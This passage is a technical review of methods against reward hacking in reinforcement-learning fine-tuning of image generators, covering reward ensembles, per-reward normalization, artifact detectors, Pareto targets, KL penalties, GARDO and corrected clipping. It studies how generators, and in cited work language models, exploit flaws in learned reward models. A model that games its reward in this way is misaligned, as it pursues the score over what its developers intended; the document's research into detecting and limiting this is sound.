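Even a large, well-calibrated reward model overlooks some defects, and training can push the generator toward them. Some researchers therefore train on several rewards at once, known as a reward ensemble. They expect each reward to lower the combined score of images that another overrates.

### When a second reward helps

Suppose two scorers rate four images for the same prompt. Scorer 1 overrates vivid color, scorer 2 overrates plain scenes, and both overrate pictures of people.

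| Image | True quality | Scorer 1 | Scorer 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Oversaturated | 5 | 6.5 | 5 | 5.75 |
| Empty background | 5 | 5 | 6.5 | 5.75 |
| Unrequested person | 5 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |

Each scorer alone ranks two flawed images above the natural one. Averaging their scores puts the natural image ahead of the oversaturated one and the one with an empty background, because only one scorer overrates each of them. The image with the unrequested person still comes first because every scorer overrates it, and adding more scorers with the same bias would not change that.

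Averaging scorers that make different errors does not always correct the ranking, however. If scorer 2 ignored color and gave the oversaturated image a 6, the average would be 6.25 and the oversaturated image would beat the natural one. The second reward has to penalize the defect, and the penalty must be large enough to offset scorer 1's error, which averaging only halves. If more saturation raised scorer 1's rating to 8 while scorer 2's stayed at 5, the average would be 6.5 and the oversaturated image would win again.

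The same limit appears in the statistics of averaging. If $K$ scorers have errors with variance $\sigma^2$, and any two scorers' errors have correlation $\rho$, the variance of the average error is

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{K}\right)$$

Averaging five scorers cuts the error variance by 80% if their errors are uncorrelated, but by only 16% if the errors have a correlation of 0.8. At that correlation, no number of scorers could cut it by more than 20%. Image scorers probably have correlated errors, since many are trained on similar datasets of human choices.

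Researchers had already tested combinations of reward models on language models in 2023. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste et al.) found that combining reward models cautiously, such as by using the lowest score, greatly reduced reward hacking. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al.) found that ensembles reduced reward hacking without eliminating it, because the reward models sometimes shared the same errors.

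### Adding scores or normalizing them first

The simplest way to combine rewards is to add the raw scores and apply GRPO to the total. Each reward then counts in proportion to how much its scores vary within the group. Let reward $k$ have weight $w_k$, and let $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ be the mean and standard deviation of its scores in the group. The advantage of image $i$ is

$$\hat{A}^i_{\mathrm{raw}} = \frac{1}{\sigma_{\mathrm{sum}}}\sum_k w_k\,\sigma_k\, z_k^i \qquad\text{with}\quad z_k^i = \frac{R_k(x_0^i,c)-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

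where $\sigma_{\mathrm{sum}}$ is the standard deviation of the weighted total. The effective weight of a reward is therefore $w_k\sigma_k$, so a reward with a wide range can dominate even if the developer gives all rewards the same weight.

For Qwen-Image-2.0-RL, Xu and colleagues avoid this by normalizing each reward within the group before adding:

$$\hat{A}^i = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,\frac{R_k(x_0^i,c)-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}, \qquad \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k = 1$$

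The next table compares the two methods for a group of four images. The aesthetic scores have a narrow range, like those of HPSv2, while the alignment scores are on a scale from 1 to 5. Both rewards have equal weight.

| Image | Aesthetic score | Alignment score | Advantage, raw sum | Advantage, normalized first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 3.0 | −1.38 | 0.00 |
| B | 0.28 | 4.0 | 1.44 | 0.71 |
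| C | 0.26 | 3.5 | −0.06 | −0.71 |
| D | 0.28 | 3.5 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The raw sum gives nearly the same advantages as the alignment score alone, which would yield −1.41, 1.41, 0 and 0. Image C has the lowest aesthetic score but receives almost no penalty for it. Normalizing the scores before summing them makes this penalty substantial, and image A's high aesthetic score then makes up for its poor alignment.

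Xu and colleagues also vary the weights by type of prompt to keep training from settling on one dominant style. The portrait reward counts more for portraits, and the alignment reward counts more for prompts that ask for lettering.

*GDPO* (2026), a paper on language models, gives another reason to normalize rewards separately, which is that normalizing only the total discards information. Suppose that each group contains two images and that two rewards can each be 0 or 1. In the first group, one image scores higher on one reward and the same on the other. In the second group, one image scores higher on both. The totals differ by 1 in the first group and by 2 in the second, but GRPO gives advantages of 1 and −1 in both. Normalizing each reward before adding them gives 1 and −1 in the first group and 2 and −2 in the second. *GDPO* then rescales the results across the whole batch so that they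 don't grow as developers add rewards. When language models were trained to call software tools, this method improved both the format and the correctness of the calls more than ordinary GRPO did.

However, separate normalization can amplify noise. If the aesthetic differences in the table were only noise, they would barely affect the raw sum but would make up half of the signal after separate normalization.

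### How well combined rewards have worked

Wang and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev on a raw sum of HPSv2 and CLIP scores. Compared with training on HPSv2 alone, this raised the UniGenBench score from 58.77 to 61.81, the style score from 75.20 to 84.92, and the GenEval score from 59.31 to 64.85. Adding CLIP reversed the decline in prompt-following, but the UniGenBench score was only half a point above the untrained model's. Training on UnifiedReward alone produced a higher UniGenBench score of 63.62.

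The images from the combined run still showed some reward hacking. CLIP probably penalized pictures that departed from the requested style or content but gave little reason to avoid strong color in general. (Another table in the same paper attributes the 58.77 to the combined run. That label is probably a mistake, since the other figures in the row also match the run on HPSv2 alone.)

Hong and colleagues trained Janus-Pro with both HPS, which had favored vivid pictures, and Grounding DINO, which had favored plain ones. The combination gave steadier, more moderate gains across the metrics. On the 7-billion-parameter model, it scored 0.478 on WISE for consistency with the prompt, higher than either reward alone, and also scored highest on realism and aesthetics.

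Yet the images were still saturated, and the artifacts remained because neither reward reliably penalizes them. Hong and colleagues attribute the saturation to training that still favored gains in HPS. Grounding DINO checks for objects and does not directly penalize bright color, so it resembles the scorer in the earlier example that ignores saturation.

Using more rewards did not solve the problem either. Hong and colleagues also tested the four-reward combination from an earlier system, T2I-R1, which adds ORM and a visual question-answering model to HPS and Grounding DINO. On the larger Janus-Pro, realism rose only from 0.570 with two rewards to 0.593 with four, and consistency fell slightly.

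A preference reward can also correct faults in a reward that only checks for objects. Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, trained a generator with GenEval's object checks as the reward. The generator often drew the requested objects with a simplified background or none at all. When they added HPS, a preference reward, the objects remained and the scenes became richer and more natural, though they show this only with example images. They report that adding HPS delayed reward hacking and made it less severe, but that shortcuts could still dominate in long runs. They therefore recommend stopping training early.

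Liang and colleagues also measured how much training on several rewards together slows progress on each one. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for 300 iterations with equal weights on CLIP, HPSv2.1 and GenEval. With GRPO, the GenEval score reached 0.771, compared with 0.962 when GenEval was the only reward. Like PPO, their method trains a network to predict the reward during denoising, but the network has a separate output for each reward. It reached 0.924 with three rewards and 0.976 with one. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, using one shared output lowered the GenEval score from 0.499 to 0.424. They attribute the drop to the rewards having different scales and measuring different visual qualities.

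Some of the slower progress may be worthwhile if the lost points came from hacking. Progress was also slower because the three-reward runs divided their prompts among three datasets, so they trained on fewer GenEval prompts per iteration.

### ArtifactReward

Since no existing reward reliably penalized malformed objects, Hong and colleagues built one that did, ArtifactReward. To compute it, they ask Qwen2.5-VL-7B whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts and use the probability of "no" as the score. They used about 200 images, labeled as with or without artifacts, to improve the wording of the question, and did not change the model's weights.

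An automatic procedure did the rephrasing. It began with a short question about unrealistic artifacts, and Qwen answered it for the labeled images. The procedure then collected samples of wrong answers, generated critiques of the question from them, and wrote new versions to address the critiques. It scored each version by

$$LL = y\log p_{\mathrm{yes}} + (1-y)\log(1-p_{\mathrm{yes}})$$

where $y$ is 1 for an image with artifacts and 0 for a clean one, and $p_{\mathrm{yes}}$ is the probability of "yes". This score is highest when the model confidently gives the right answer. The best versions went into the next round. Hong and colleagues give an example of an optimized question that mentions irregular lighting, object placement and blending errors, and tells the model to disregard deliberate artistic styles and surreal elements.

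On the 202 pairs of clean and malformed images, ArtifactReward scored the clean image higher in 161, the malformed one higher in 39, and both equally in 2, for an accuracy of 0.80. Hong and colleagues do not say whether these pairs were separate from the roughly 200 images used to optimize the question. If the two sets overlapped, the reward's accuracy on new images could be lower than 0.80.

The training results do not depend on that test. Hong and colleagues added ArtifactReward to five reward setups. The table shows WISE scores for the 7-billion-parameter Janus-Pro before and after the addition.

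| Other rewards | Consistency | Realism | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 0.4160 → 0.4255 | 0.4745 → 0.6605 | 0.6530 → 0.5815 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.4445 → 0.4470 | 0.5170 → 0.6295 | 0.5435 → 0.5465 |
| ORM | 0.4420 → 0.4665 | 0.5800 → 0.6355 | 0.5975 → 0.5840 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.4780 → 0.4775 | 0.5697 → 0.6470 | 0.6755 → 0.5880 |
| Four rewards (T2I-R1) | 0.4655 → 0.4945 | 0.5925 → 0.6450 | 0.6730 → 0.6000 |

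Realism rose in every setup, and it rose most with HPS. Adding ArtifactReward to HPS and Grounding DINO raised realism by 0.077, while adding the two other rewards from T2I-R1 raised it by only 0.023. This is good evidence that what a new reward penalizes matters more than the number of rewards.

The aesthetic score fell in four of the five setups, including a drop from 0.6530 to 0.5815 with HPS. Hong and colleagues attribute the decline to less exaggerated color. That seems plausible, since their example images are less saturated, and the aesthetic score with HPS remained above the untrained model's 0.5528. If they are right, part of the earlier aesthetic gain came from reward hacking.

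The score for how accurately the images matched reality also rose much higher with a different judge, EvalAlign, from 0.854 with HPS alone to 1.068 with ArtifactReward added. However, both judges are models, and ArtifactReward is also a vision-language model, which chose the wrong image in almost a fifth of the pairs. Longer training might produce images that exploit those errors.

### Vetoes instead of added rewards

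A detector that adds points for clean images gives the generator something else to exploit. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* describes a way for the company Arena to use detectors without this drawback. Arena's system normalizes three rewards separately and adds them with equal weights. One predicts human preferences, another checks for everything the prompt requests, and the third penalizes unwanted additions. Detectors for known exploits, such as garbled text, can only cancel a positive preference reward:

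$$\bar z_{\mathrm{pref}} = z_{\mathrm{pref}} - v\,\max(z_{\mathrm{pref}},\,0)$$

Here $z_{\mathrm{pref}}$ is the normalized preference reward, and $v$ is 1 if a detector finds an exploit and 0 otherwise. An attractive image with garbled text might have its preference reward cut from 1.2 to 0. An image whose reward is already −0.5 keeps it, and an image without garbled text gets no bonus. The method is limited because developers must know about an exploit before they can write a detector for it.

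The reward for avoiding unwanted additions applies only when a language model classifies the prompt as strict. If someone asks for a country road in an Impressionist style, adding flowers is a reasonable artistic choice. In a check on 400 prompts, the classifier matched human labels 89.5% of the time.

Arena reports that a plain weighted average of rewards worked less well than its full method. In blind comparisons by users of its website, the full method raised FLUX.2-dev's rating from 1133 to 1202. Ideogram-4, a stronger generator, gained only 20 points, from 1204 to 1224, with margins of error of 4 and 13 points. Votes from people are better evidence than a model's scores. But the preference reward was trained on about 5 million earlier votes from the same site, so other groups of users might see less improvement.

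### Avoiding trades between rewards

In a weighted sum, a large gain on one reward can outweigh a loss on another. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that after 400 steps of training on CLIP alone, the CLIP score was 7.3% higher, while HPS was 2.8% lower and HP, another preference scorer, was 4.4% lower. The paper's method tries to improve several rewards together by giving the generator a separate target for each prompt.

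The original generator first makes 50 images for the prompt, and each reward model scores them. One image dominates another if it scores at least as high on every reward and higher on at least one. The images that no other image dominates form the Pareto frontier. Suppose three images score (0.9, 0.5), (0.7, 0.8) and (0.6, 0.6) on two rewards. The second dominates the third, but neither of the first two dominates the other, so they form the frontier.

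During training, the method matches new images that fall short of the frontier with points on it, using optimal transport, a mathematical technique for moving one distribution to another at the lowest total cost:

$$\min_{\gamma}\sum_{m,j}\gamma_{mj}\,\|\mathbf{R}(y_m)-\mathbf{R}(x_j)\|^2$$

$\mathbf{R}$ is an image's list of reward scores, $y_m$ is a new image, $x_j$ is an image on the frontier, and $\gamma_{mj}$ is the weight linking $y_m$ and $x_j$. The method then trains the generator to reduce this loss by following the reward models' gradients, as DRaFT does, instead of using GRPO.

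Ba and colleagues argue that reward hacking occurs because ordinary training does not account for how high the rewards can reasonably go for each prompt. The usual loss is $C - \sum_k w_k R_k$, with the same constant $C$ for every prompt. The constant has no effect on the gradient, so this loss pushes the rewards upward without a stopping point. A frontier made from the original generator's own images provides a stopping point for each prompt, because the generator can already reach the scores on that frontier.

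GPT-4o periodically inspects the images for early signs of collapse. If it finds any, the method drops the reward responsible and returns to an earlier version of the generator. The main experiment, which trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo, began with four rewards. The method dropped CLIP and HPS and kept HP and ICT, a prompt-matching scorer. Training then continued with frontiers built from the generator's latest images, which let the targets rise.

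The table shows how often the trained generator's images beat the original generator's on each reward, on both retained rewards, and on all four. The weighted sum uses all four rewards, with ICT, HP, CLIP and HPS weighted 2:3:2:3.

| Training method | ICT (%) | HP (%) | CLIP (%) | HPS (%) | ICT and HP (%) | All four (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HP only | 52.45 | 90.26 | 44.30 | 57.29 | 36.15 | 13.73 |
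| Weighted sum | 50.80 | 56.43 | 46.51 | 86.03 | 28.31 | 13.42 |
| Pareto-guided | 56.43 | 85.23 | 43.63 | 61.70 | 47.98 | 17.10 |

The Pareto-guided method was the best at improving several scores together, but it still involved trade-offs. Its images beat the original generator's on CLIP less than half the time, and on HPS much less often than the weighted sum's images did. Because the method trains on these scores, a scorer it did not train on, such as PickScore, is more informative. The method raised the average PickScore from 22.74 to 22.82, while the weighted sum lowered it to 22.68.

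Ten people also compared images for 300 prompts. They preferred the Pareto-guided images 76.3% of the time over images from the original generator, 79.6% over those from the weighted sum, and only 61.3% over those from training on HP alone. The last result suggests that much of the improvement came from choosing a good scorer.

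## The case for limiting how far the generator moves

The Pareto-guided method caps how high each reward can go. Another approach leaves the reward alone and limits how far training can move the generator from its starting point. Its supporters argue that every reward model is imperfect and that enough optimization will turn any imperfection into worse pictures. He, Ye and colleagues (2025) point out in *GARDO* that even a larger reward model remains unreliable on images unlike those it learned from. The theorem by Skalse and colleagues supports this view, since it implies that practically every reward model for images is hackable. A better reward may only postpone hacking, so developers should also restrain the optimization.

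### What the KL penalty does

The usual restraint is the KL penalty, and its effect is easiest to see for a single prompt. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the generator produces image $x$, and $p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)$ the probability that the reference model does. Training seeks the $p$ that maximizes the average reward minus $\beta$ times the divergence:

$$\sum_x p(x)\,R(x) \;-\; \beta\sum_x p(x)\ln\frac{p(x)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)}$$

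The probabilities must add up to 1, so making one image more likely makes others less likely. At the best $p$, no such transfer can raise the objective. Its derivative with respect to $p(x)$, which is $R(x) - \beta\ln\frac{p(x)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)} - \beta$, must therefore have the same value for every image. Solving for $p(x)$ gives

$$p^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\,e^{R(x)/\beta}$$

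where $Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The best generator is thus the reference model with each image's probability multiplied by $e^{R(x)/\beta}$ and then rescaled. He and colleagues use this result to compare two images:

$$\frac{p^*(x^1)}{p^*(x^2)} = \frac{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^1)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^2)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R(x^1)-R(x^2)}{\beta}\right)$$

Suppose the reference model produces a natural image 90% of the time and an oversaturated one 10% of the time. People prefer the natural image, but a biased scorer gives it 0.6 and the oversaturated one 0.7. The table shows how often the best generator produces the oversaturated image at different penalty strengths.

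| $\beta$ | Factor by which the odds of oversaturation grow | Share of oversaturated images |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 1 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 1.22 | 12% |
| 0.1 | 2.72 | 23% |
| 0.05 | 7.39 | 45% |
| 0.02 | 148 | 94% |
| 0 (no penalty) | no limit | 100% |

A stronger penalty reduces the damage, but the share of the image scoring 0.7 stays above 10% at every finite $\beta$. The penalty also reduces real improvements by the same amount, since this share would have grown by the same factor if the image had truly been better.

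The formula suggests that the penalty works best against images the reference model almost never makes. If one image is a million times rarer than another under the reference model, its score must be higher by $\beta\ln(10^6)$, or about $13.8\beta$, before the two become equally common. Strange images therefore remain rare unless they score much higher than ordinary ones. The penalty does less to prevent vivid color and unrequested people, because ordinary generators already produce them fairly often.

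The penalty also preserves variety. In the earlier example, photographs averaged a reward of 0.81 and watercolors 0.80, so producing only photographs gave the highest average reward. With the penalty, if the reference model makes each half the time and $\beta$ is 0.05, the best generator makes photographs 55% of the time.

These calculations simplify GRPO, which normalizes the rewards and applies the penalty at every denoising step. *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the steps one at a time. In that analysis, the best step balances the reward it is likely to lead to against its divergence from the reference model's step.

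### Flow-GRPO with and without the penalty

Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on three rewards, each with and without a KL penalty. To check for reward hacking, they generated images from DrawBench, a varied set of prompts, and scored them with models that had not supplied the reward.

| Reward | KL penalty | Score on that reward | Aesthetics | DeQA (image quality) | ImageReward | UnifiedReward |
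|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | – | – | 5.39 | 4.07 | 0.87 | 3.33 |
| GenEval | no | 0.95 | 4.93 | 2.77 | 0.44 | 2.94 |
| GenEval | yes | 0.95 | 5.25 | 4.01 | 1.03 | 3.51 |
| Text accuracy | no | 0.93 | 5.13 | 3.66 | 0.58 | 3.15 |
| Text accuracy | yes | 0.92 | 5.32 | 4.06 | 0.95 | 3.42 |
| PickScore | no | 23.41 | 6.15 | 4.16 | 1.24 | 3.57 |
| PickScore | yes | 23.31 | 5.92 | 4.22 | 1.28 | 3.66 |

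The two GenEval runs reached the same score, up from 0.63 before training, but their images differed greatly in quality. Without the penalty, the DeQA score fell from 4.07 to 2.77 and the ImageReward score halved. With it, the DeQA score barely changed and the ImageReward score rose. The text runs show a similar but smaller difference.

The PickScore runs have similar quality scores. Liu and colleagues think this is because PickScore overlaps with the measures they used as checks. The damage in these runs was the loss of variety described earlier, which they show in example images but do not measure.

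The KL penalty slowed training, especially early on, but the penalized runs eventually reached nearly the same rewards as the unpenalized ones. Liu and colleagues conclude that the penalty is not equivalent to stopping early, because an unpenalized run stopped in time to preserve quality would have had a lower reward. They acknowledge that the penalized generator still hacked the reward on some prompts.

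### Does the penalty only delay hacking?

Liang and colleagues disagree. They found that a KL penalty slowed reward growth, but that images from runs with and without the penalty showed similar hacking once the runs reached comparable rewards. They think the penalty mainly delays hacking. They give no measurements or example images for this comparison.

There is a theoretical reason to expect such a result. Imagine an ideal form of training in which each update multiplies every image's probability by $e^{\eta R(x)}$, for a small step size $\eta$, and then rescales. After $n$ updates without a penalty, the generator is

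$$p_n(x) \propto p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\,e^{n\eta R(x)}$$

This is the best penalized generator for $\beta = 1/(n\eta)$. In the two-image example, unpenalized training would pass through 12%, 23%, 45% and 94% oversaturation on its way to 100%, and a penalized run would stop at one of those points. Any two runs with the same average reward would produce the same mix of images, so the penalty would be equivalent to early stopping.

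Real training differs because all images depend on the same network weights. An update that helps the generator draw the right number of giraffes can also simplify the background, which an object detector ignores. Such side effects can accumulate if nothing in the training objective counts against them. A penalty on how far the generator moves pushes training to undo changes that do not raise the reward, so a penalized run can reach the same score with less damage. The GenEval results from Liu and colleagues fit this explanation.

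Further evidence comes from experiments by He and colleagues with DiffusionNFT, a reinforcement learning method that adds noise to finished images and trains on the noisy versions. They again used GenEval as the reward for training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium.

| Training | Steps | GenEval | Aesthetics | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.63 | 5.07 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| No penalty | 400 | 0.94 | 4.23 | 5.66 | 11.78 |
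| KL penalty | 400 | 0.72 | 4.87 | 11.51 | 13.87 |
| KL penalty | 1,200 | 0.90 | 4.55 | 10.04 | 13.70 |

Diversity here is the average difference between images for the same prompt, measured with DINOv3, a general-purpose vision model. The last row and the unpenalized run have fairly similar GenEval scores, but the penalized images score far higher on HPSv3. This contradicts the claim that equal rewards mean equal hacking. Yet between steps 400 and 1,200 of the penalized run, both quality scores fell as GenEval rose, so Liang and colleagues seem to be right that hacking can keep growing under a penalty. Diversity was also well below its starting level in every run.

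Kang and colleagues compared two methods that both use a KL penalty and that reached nearly equal rewards. The reward was an aesthetics predictor that each method could query only a limited number of times, so both also trained on learned approximations of it. One method, SEIKO, reached an aesthetics score of 7.80 but an ImageReward score of −1.69, which indicates that its images no longer matched their prompts. Their own method scored 7.87 on aesthetics and 1.14 on ImageReward, with more than twice the diversity. The KL penalty evidently did not prevent the damage in SEIKO, but the comparison also shows that methods can reach similar rewards with very different amounts of damage.

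Liang and colleagues' finding is therefore evidence against relying on a KL penalty to make a flawed reward safe to maximize. A strong enough penalty can still help by keeping the generator from reaching the rewards at which the images deteriorate. The finding does not rule this out, because a comparison made at those rewards would exclude such a run.

Differences in setup may explain the conflict with Liu and colleagues' results. For GenEval, Liang and colleagues gave a reward of 1 if an image passed every check and 0 otherwise, while Liu and colleagues gave partial credit. The two groups also used different training algorithms.

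### GARDO's selective penalty

He and colleagues accept that a KL penalty limits hacking but object to applying it to every image. They argue that it only slows learning on images the reward model ranks correctly. They also object to keeping the reference model fixed because, by the formula above, an image that model rarely makes will stay rare even if it scores as well as a common one. Their method, GARDO, changes which images incur the penalty, updates the reference model and adds an incentive for diversity.

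To find suspicious images, GARDO compares the training reward with two other scorers, the aesthetics predictor and ImageReward. It calculates the share of other images in the batch that an image beats on each score, written $w$, and then takes the difference:

$$U(x) = w\big(R(x)\big) - \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[w\big(R_{\mathrm{aes}}(x)\big) + w\big(R_{\mathrm{IR}}(x)\big)\Big]$$

An image that beats 90% of the others on text accuracy but only 30% on aesthetics and 20% on ImageReward gets $U = 0.9 - 0.25 = 0.65$. Such a large gap suggests that the image's training reward is too high. The KL penalty initially applies only to the 10% of images with the highest $U$. This share grows when the average $U$ rises above its recent range and shrinks when the average falls below that range. The aesthetics and ImageReward scores are not part of the reward. When He and colleagues instead trained on a weighted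 sum of all three scores, text accuracy improved much more slowly.

GARDO also replaces the reference model with a copy of the current generator whenever the divergence passes a threshold, or after 100 training steps at the latest. This keeps the penalty from growing until it outweighs the reward, but it also removes any fixed limit on how far the generator can move in total. In the ideal case, each round multiplies the probabilities by $e^{R(x)/\beta}$ again, so $n$ rounds have the same effect as one round with $\beta/n$. In the two-image example, five rounds at $\beta = 0.5$ would produce 23% oversaturated images, the same as one round at 0.1. GARDO therefore depends heavily on its other scorers to detect bad images.

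To encourage diversity, GARDO multiplies each positive advantage by the image's distance from its nearest neighbor in the group, again measured with DINOv3. If two images both have an advantage of 1.2 and their distances are 0.4 and 0.1, their new advantages are 0.48 and 0.12, so the more distinctive image has four times as much influence. GARDO does not scale negative advantages this way, so the generator isn't rewarded for images that are unusual but bad.

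The main experiments trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with GRPO for 2,000 steps on GenEval or 600 steps on text accuracy.

| Reward and method | Score on that reward | PickScore | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.63 (GenEval), 0.58 (text) | 22.40 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| GenEval, no penalty | 0.95 | 21.92 | 6.73 | 15.60 |
| GenEval, uniform KL | 0.81 | 22.50 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
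| GenEval, GARDO without diversity incentive | 0.95 | 22.10 | 8.61 | 19.98 |
| GenEval, GARDO | 0.95 | 22.34 | 9.27 | 24.95 |
| Text, no penalty | 0.93 | 21.82 | 8.11 | 18.15 |
| Text, uniform KL | 0.86 | 22.45 | 9.89 | 21.32 |
| Text, GARDO | 0.92 | 22.41 | 9.75 | 21.60 |

GARDO learned about as fast as unpenalized training and did much less damage. On GenEval, much of the benefit came from the diversity incentive, which raised HPSv3 as well as diversity. The uniform penalty produced slightly better PickScore and HPSv3 results on both tasks, but lower rewards. GARDO's main advantage is thus a better trade-off between speed and quality. The table leaves out the aesthetics and ImageReward results because GARDO uses those scorers to choose which images to penalize, so they are not independent checks.

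The uniform penalty was also unusually strong. In that run, He and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.01 and did not divide the rewards by their standard deviation. Rewards between 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so skipping the division makes the penalty at least twice as strong relative to the reward. The penalty was therefore equivalent to a $\beta$ of at least 0.02 in ordinary GRPO, which is at least five times the 0.004 that Liu and colleagues used for the same tasks. A weaker penalty would probably have narrowed the gap in speed.

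A heavy penalty also clearly limits how well a generator learns to draw more objects than its training prompts asked for, but a mild one need not. In a test by He and colleagues, the original generator drew ten objects correctly 1% of the time. After training on prompts for one to nine objects, its accuracy on ten rose to 9% with $\beta = 0.04$, 27% with $\beta = 0.01$, 28% without a penalty and 38% with GARDO. In a similar test by Liu and colleagues, training on two to four objects with a mild penalty raised accuracy on five or six from 13% to 48%.

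These rewards check for objects or text, whereas oversaturation arose from scorers that predict human preference. He and colleagues did use one such scorer, HPSv2, as the reward in one experiment, on FLUX.1-dev. They report that GARDO scored better on other measures than both Flow-GRPO and the original generator, and that Flow-GRPO's images contained unnecessary or unwanted detail. Still, GARDO can only flag an image when the scorers disagree, so if they all overrate pictures of people, it won't flag an image for including a person the prompt didn't request.

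### Repairing the clip

GRPO already has a limit on how much one batch can change the generator, since it clips the ratio $\rho$ between the new and old probabilities of a denoising step. *GRPO-Guard* traces the failure of this limit in flow models to the formula for Gaussian probabilities. Let $\Delta\mu$ be the difference between the centers of the old and new step distributions, and $z$ the random noise that the sampler drew. Then

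$$\log\rho = -\frac{\|\Delta\mu\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2\,\Delta t} - \frac{\Delta\mu\cdot z}{\sigma_t\sqrt{\Delta t}}$$

The second term averages zero, but the first is never positive, which pulls the ratio below 1. In a Flow-GRPO run, no ratios crossed the upper limit, and many crossed the lower limit only at the last denoising step. The limits therefore restrained some updates away from low-scoring images but none toward high-scoring ones.

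The correction removes the first term and rescales the rest:

$$\log\hat\rho = \sigma_t\sqrt{\Delta t}\left(\log\rho + \frac{\|\Delta\mu\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2\,\Delta t}\right) = -\Delta\mu\cdot z$$

The corrected ratios crossed the upper and lower limits about equally often at every step. The method also reweights the steps, because updates from low-noise steps had been about 20 times as large as those from high-noise steps. Reweighting reduced the variation to a factor of about 2.5.

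The table shows results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium without a KL penalty. Each pair of runs had the same number of training steps.

| Reward and method | Score on that reward | PickScore | ImageReward | UnifiedReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.58 (text), 0.63 (GenEval) | 21.5 | 1.06 | 3.31 |
| Text, Flow-GRPO | 0.94 | 20.8 | 0.82 | 3.07 |
| Text, corrected clipping | 0.93 | 21.3 | 1.06 | 3.29 |
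| GenEval, Flow-GRPO | 0.94 | 20.4 | 0.85 | 3.05 |
| GenEval, corrected clipping | 0.95 | 20.9 | 0.87 | 3.22 |

On the text task, the correction prevented nearly all of the measured damage. It helped less on GenEval, where all three quality scores remained below their starting levels. When PickScore was the reward, Flow-GRPO produced distorted bodies and almost the same face from different starting noise. The corrected method kept the faces varied and the bodies realistic. These runs are further evidence against the claim that equal rewards lead to equal hacking, since the method changed only the updates, not the reward.

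The supplement to *GRPO-Guard* compares corrected clipping with a KL penalty on the text task. The penalty slowed Flow-GRPO considerably, while corrected clipping was faster and produced better images. Using both also worked better than Flow-GRPO with the penalty alone. However, $\beta$ was 0.04 in this comparison, ten times the value Liu and colleagues chose for text, so it is weak evidence of how corrected clipping compares with a well-tuned penalty.

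*GRPO-Guard* also acknowledges that better clipping cannot eliminate reward hacking caused by flaws in the reward model. Clipping limits the size of each update, but many small updates can still move the generator far in the wrong direction.

### Other restraints on training

Developers can also train on only some of the denoising steps. Xu and colleagues did this to slow hacking in Qwen-Image-2.0-RL, selecting mostly high-noise steps. High-noise steps determine a picture's layout and low-noise steps its fine detail, so this choice may give the generator fewer chances to adjust textures to raise its score. It would not prevent every kind of hacking. *GRPO-Guard* examined a hacked generator step by step and found overly simple layouts at high noise as well as a loss of fine detail at low noise.

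Kang and colleagues made the opposite choice and gave high-noise steps less weight. When they weighted all steps equally, the aesthetics reward eventually rose higher, but prompt match and diversity fell significantly. The difference in weighting probably comes from how the methods assign rewards. Kang and colleagues estimate the finished image from a partly denoised one, and the estimate is least reliable when most of the image is still noise. GRPO avoids this problem by scoring the finished image.

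Xu and colleagues also changed how they used classifier-free guidance. When they used it both to generate the training images and to compute the updates, training became unstable and the images eventually collapsed. Leaving it out entirely caused the loss of artistic styles described earlier. Using it only to generate the images kept training stable and preserved what the original generator could do.

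Methods such as DRaFT, which follow the reward model's gradient, allow another kind of restraint. The reward can rise sharply after changes to an image that are too small for people to notice, and the gradient then points toward those changes. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026) smooths the reward's gradients to make training less sensitive to these sharp rises. GRPO uses only the scores of finished images, so this technique does not apply to it directly.

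The simplest way to limit how far the generator moves is to stop training early. Liang and colleagues recommend this as a safeguard even when training uses several rewards, while *GRPO-Guard* warns that stopping too soon can miss real improvements. The right time to stop also varies widely. In the HPS-family runs described earlier, FLUX.1-dev collapsed at around step 160 and Janus-Pro after step 1,200. Developers therefore need a held-out metric that declines when the pictures get worse.

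## Whether inflated score differences explain reward hacking

People who favor limiting how far the generator can move expect any imperfect reward model to cause hacking eventually. Wang and colleagues propose a more specific cause. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of a group's scores, which turns tiny differences into large advantages. Part of this theory is arithmetic and can be checked directly. The revised version of their paper also includes an experiment that separates the effect of using win rates from the effect of the new judge that produces them.

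### Advantages do not grow as scores converge

An image's advantage is $\Delta r/\sigma_r$, the distance of its score from the group's mean divided by the group's standard deviation. The formula suggests updates that grow as $1/\sigma_r$, but that would happen only if $\Delta r$ stayed fixed while $\sigma_r$ shrank. The standard deviation is a kind of average of these distances, so they shrink together. Since $\sigma_r^2$ is the mean of the squared distances, a group of $G$ images always has

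$$\sum_{i=1}^{G}\big(\hat{A}^i\big)^2=\frac{\sum_i (\Delta r_i)^2}{\sigma_r^2}=\frac{G\,\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_r^2}=G$$

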